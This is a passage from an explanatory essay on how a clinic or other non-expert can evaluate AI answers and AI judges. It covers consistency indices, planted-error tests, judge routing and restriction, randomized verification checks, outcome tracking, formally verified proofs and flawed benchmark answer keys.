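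Suppose a judge scores three answers twice each and gives them 9 and 7, 6 and 4, and 3 and 1. The averages are 8, 5 and 2. Using the usual formulas for variance, the variation between cases is 18 and the variation between repeats is 2, so the index is 18/2 = 9. A second judge gives 7 and 5, 6 and 4, and 5 and 3. This judge is just as consistent but hardly separates the answers, so the index is only 1. With many cases, random scores would also give an index of about 1.

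The ratio improves on a test of repeat consistency, like the one that used duplicate eye photographs, because a judge who gave every answer a 7 would pass that test perfectly. But a high ratio doesn't show that the judge separates cases by the right quality. Someone who scored answers only by length would get a very high one. The family doctor with the outdated rule could also get a high ratio by applying the rule the same way every time. Many AI judges can be set to give nearly identical scores to repeated inputs, which raises the ratio without making the scores more accurate.

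A low index is more informative. If a judge can't score the same answer similarly twice, the clinic has good reason to find somebody else, or at least to average several of that judge's scores.

### Trying judges on questions with known answers

The clinic can test judges' accuracy directly by mixing in answers it already knows to be right or wrong, such as those from published cases with a confirmed diagnosis or from questions a nephrologist has settled. It can also have judges answer the questions themselves, because the private-solver model predicts that someone who does no better than guessing will judge poorly.

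Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. A judge who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The clinic also needs planted errors that resemble the ones its AI system makes. Judges may catch an absurd dose invented for the test but miss a plausible but wrong one that the system recommends.

Memorised answers can also spoil the test. Apartsin and Aperstein trained a very small model on 200 public science questions until it answered every one correctly. GPT-4o mini scored 84.5% on those questions. On new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. Similarly, an AI judge that has read a published case can grade answers to it well without understanding the disease.

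Even with new questions, success may not carry over to harder ones. Somebody was able to settle the clinic's test questions, so they are probably easier than the ones nobody can settle. Harder questions may also require a different skill. A family doctor who recognises every common drug interaction has shown good recall, which is little help with a disease the doctor has never seen.

Sorting the test questions by difficulty shows how the judge's accuracy changes as they get harder. If accuracy falls from 95% on the easiest third to 80% on the middle third and 60% on the hardest, the clinic shouldn't assume it will stay above 60% on even harder questions. If accuracy stays level, the clinic has somewhat more reason to trust the judge on those questions, though accuracy could still drop suddenly.

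### Matching judges to questions and limiting their powers

A different judge can be chosen for each question, so none needs to be best at everything. The clinic could send questions about drug interactions to its pharmacist and questions about symptoms to its family doctor. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, automate this choice for AI judges. For each judge, they train a small statistical model to predict whether the judge's score will be close to a human expert's, based on features of the text such as its length, topic and reading difficulty. For each new item, the system picks the judges whose scores are most likely to be close to the expert's and gives the most reliable ones more weight.

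On summaries and on answers based on retrieved documents, this method matched human scores better than any single judge or fixed panel. But the researchers needed human scores to train the predictions, so the method suits a clinic whose expert is expensive but not a clinic without an expert. A prediction that works for ordinary summaries may also fail on an unusual kidney case, because the training data included nothing like it.

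Another approach is to limit the damage from the judge's mistakes. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) had several models answer each question and an AI judge pick the best answer. For questions with source documents, their rule keeps the majority answer if it appears in the documents. If it doesn't, the judge can replace it, but only with an answer that does. If neither answer appears there, the system may use a newly worked-out one that does.

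On 300 questions, the rule gave 52 correct answers, compared with 47 when the judge chose freely and 46 for a simple majority. On a separate set of 30, the rule gave 8 correct answers, compared with 3 when the judge chose freely and 6 for the majority. The rule changed the majority answer on 8 of those 30 questions and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

These samples are too small to establish much, and all the scores are low. Four of the rule's 8 changes used a newly worked-out answer, an advantage the free judge lacked, so the gain doesn't come only from restricting the judge. The rule also did best on arithmetic problems, but there the system used its newly worked-out answer whenever it had a usable one, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of restricting judges.

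The general idea still fits the private-solver model's prediction that a weak judge can help find errors but does harm by overruling a better system. The clinic could let its family doctor hold back any answer for further checking, but replace an answer only with advice that a current guideline supports. This would not protect against a guideline that is wrong or doesn't apply to the patient.

### Separate checks with bounded error

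Reviewers can check some claims piece by piece, so accepting them doesn't depend on the reviewers' general expertise. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives a rule for when a series of such checks is enough. Each check needs a known limit, q, on the chance that a false claim passes it, whatever the AI system says. The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails. Otherwise, the reviewer multiplies together the values of 1/q for the passed checks and accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk the reviewer is willing to take of accepting a false claim.

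Suppose an AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result C. The reviewer can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying the tables. If C contains any error, the two results will differ at least half the time. A wrong C therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five checks, each with a new random column, which is within a 5% (1 in 20) risk limit.

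People make mistakes when they carry out checks. If the reviewer does each check correctly 90% of the time, the limit on false passes rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five passes then bring the total to only 19.9, so the reviewer needs a sixth to reach 20. But every extra check is another chance to reject a correct result by mistake. With six checks, the chance of accepting a correct result is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁶, or 53%.

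Random checks work well here because one error in the table affects at least half of the possible checks. They are much less efficient when an error affects only one check. The paper's main example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one, a random check has a 5% chance of finding the problem. The reviewer would need 59 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, whereas checking each requirement once takes only 20.

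Checks on medical and legal answers rarely come with a known limit on how often a wrong answer will pass. A family doctor can check a dose, a patient's allergies and a quoted guideline, but nobody knows how often a wrong diagnosis would pass all three. An answer may also be wrong because of something the checks don't cover, such as a disease nobody considered.

### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can expose a mistake even if every judge shares it. For example, a bridge may collapse, or it may rain on a day that was forecast to be dry. Goldman's argument for judging experts by their track records depends on results like these, which a novice can observe without learning the field.

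Medical outcomes are a noisy measure of the quality of advice. Patients often recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, and the clinic sees only what happened after the treatment it chose. If better advice would raise the recovery rate from 70% to 75%, a trial would need about 1,250 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small clinic treating a rare kidney disease will never have that many patients. Outcomes may also take years to appear, as they do in studies of prostate cancer.

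Outcomes are even less informative in law, because good legal work can lose in court and many disputes settle before a court decides them. In both fields, outcomes seldom show whether one answer was right, so they are most useful for comparing reviewers over many cases.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the clearest case of people confirming work they couldn't have produced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line per second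 without stopping would take more than six months.

Nobody had to read the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, because Alpöge released it in the formal language Lean, so a computer could trace every step back to the accepted axioms. The two communities around Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that separate computer checks also confirmed it and that a 76,000-line version was posted on 25 November.

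When a program checks a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture, that the proof adds no assumptions, and that the program works. They can do this without being able to prove the hypothesis themselves. The statement is far shorter than the proof, many mathematicians can read it, and a second checking program can test the first. A working program also rejects a false step no matter how persuasive it sounds.

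Formal proof cannot settle most questions in medicine or law. Whether a drug is the best next step for a patient depends on uncertain facts about the patient, on studies of other people and on what the patient wants. Doctors have no agreed axioms from which to derive the answer. Legal rules look more like a formal system, but their wording leaves room for interpretation, authorities conflict, and several answers may be defensible. A computer could check that a conclusion follows from a set of written rules, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether those rules were the right ones and fit the facts.

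Software can check parts of an answer even when no reviewer is competent to judge all of it. It can recalculate a dose, compare a prescription with a list of known drug interactions, work out a filing deadline or confirm that a cited case exists. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the rest, including whether a diagnosis is correct, which a correctly calculated dose doesn't establish.

### When the answer key is wrong

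Experts' own solutions can be wrong too, even in a subject with exact answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from researchers in theoretical physics. Most would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring areas considerably longer. The answers are numbers or sequences that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and programming tools, got 49 right.

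Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more answers wrong. When they looked closely and consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in each of those cases. If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have counted the experts' mistakes as the model's.

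This correction can miss a mistake that the expert and the model share, because it relies on disagreement to prompt people to look again. A shared mistake is unlikely when the answers are this hard to guess, but it is possible because some of the experts had used AI tools while solving their problems.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions from six well-known physics tests and classified each apparent mistake as the fault of the model, the automatic grader, or a flawed question or answer key. For three of the tests, the model was at fault in only 4 of the 152 cases reviewed. In one case, a grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

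GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one of the other tests rose from 47% to 79% after the review. The physicists reviewed only the questions that the model had repeatedly got wrong, and removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions stayed in if the model's answer had matched an incorrect answer key. The corrected score may therefore be too high, although the original was clearly too low.

These studies suggest a way to investigate a disagreement without deciding in advance who is right. Suppose the clinic's AI system recommends a lower dose of a drug than the pharmacist does.

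1. **Check that they disagree.** The two may have expressed the same daily dose in different ways, like the two forms of the rope tension.
2. **Check the question.** If it doesn't give the patient's weight or say how to measure kidney function, both doses could be reasonable under different assumptions. Chandra and colleagues found two problems that had not fully specified such conventions, and accepted more than one answer.
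3. **Find the first point where the reasoning splits.** The AI system and the pharmacist may agree on everything except which formula to use for kidney function. That is a much smaller question than which dose is right.
4. **Settle that point with evidence from neither side.** The drug's official dosing information may name the formula. If no document settles it, the clinic can ask an outside expert to work out the dose before seeing either answer, so that neither one influences the result.
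5. **Record the cause, including "unresolved".** The AI system, the pharmacist, the question or the reference source may be at fault, and more than one of them can be. Forcing every case into a win for one side would corrupt the track records that the clinic is trying to build.

The clinic should put a random sample of agreed answers through the last two steps as well, to catch errors that its judges share.
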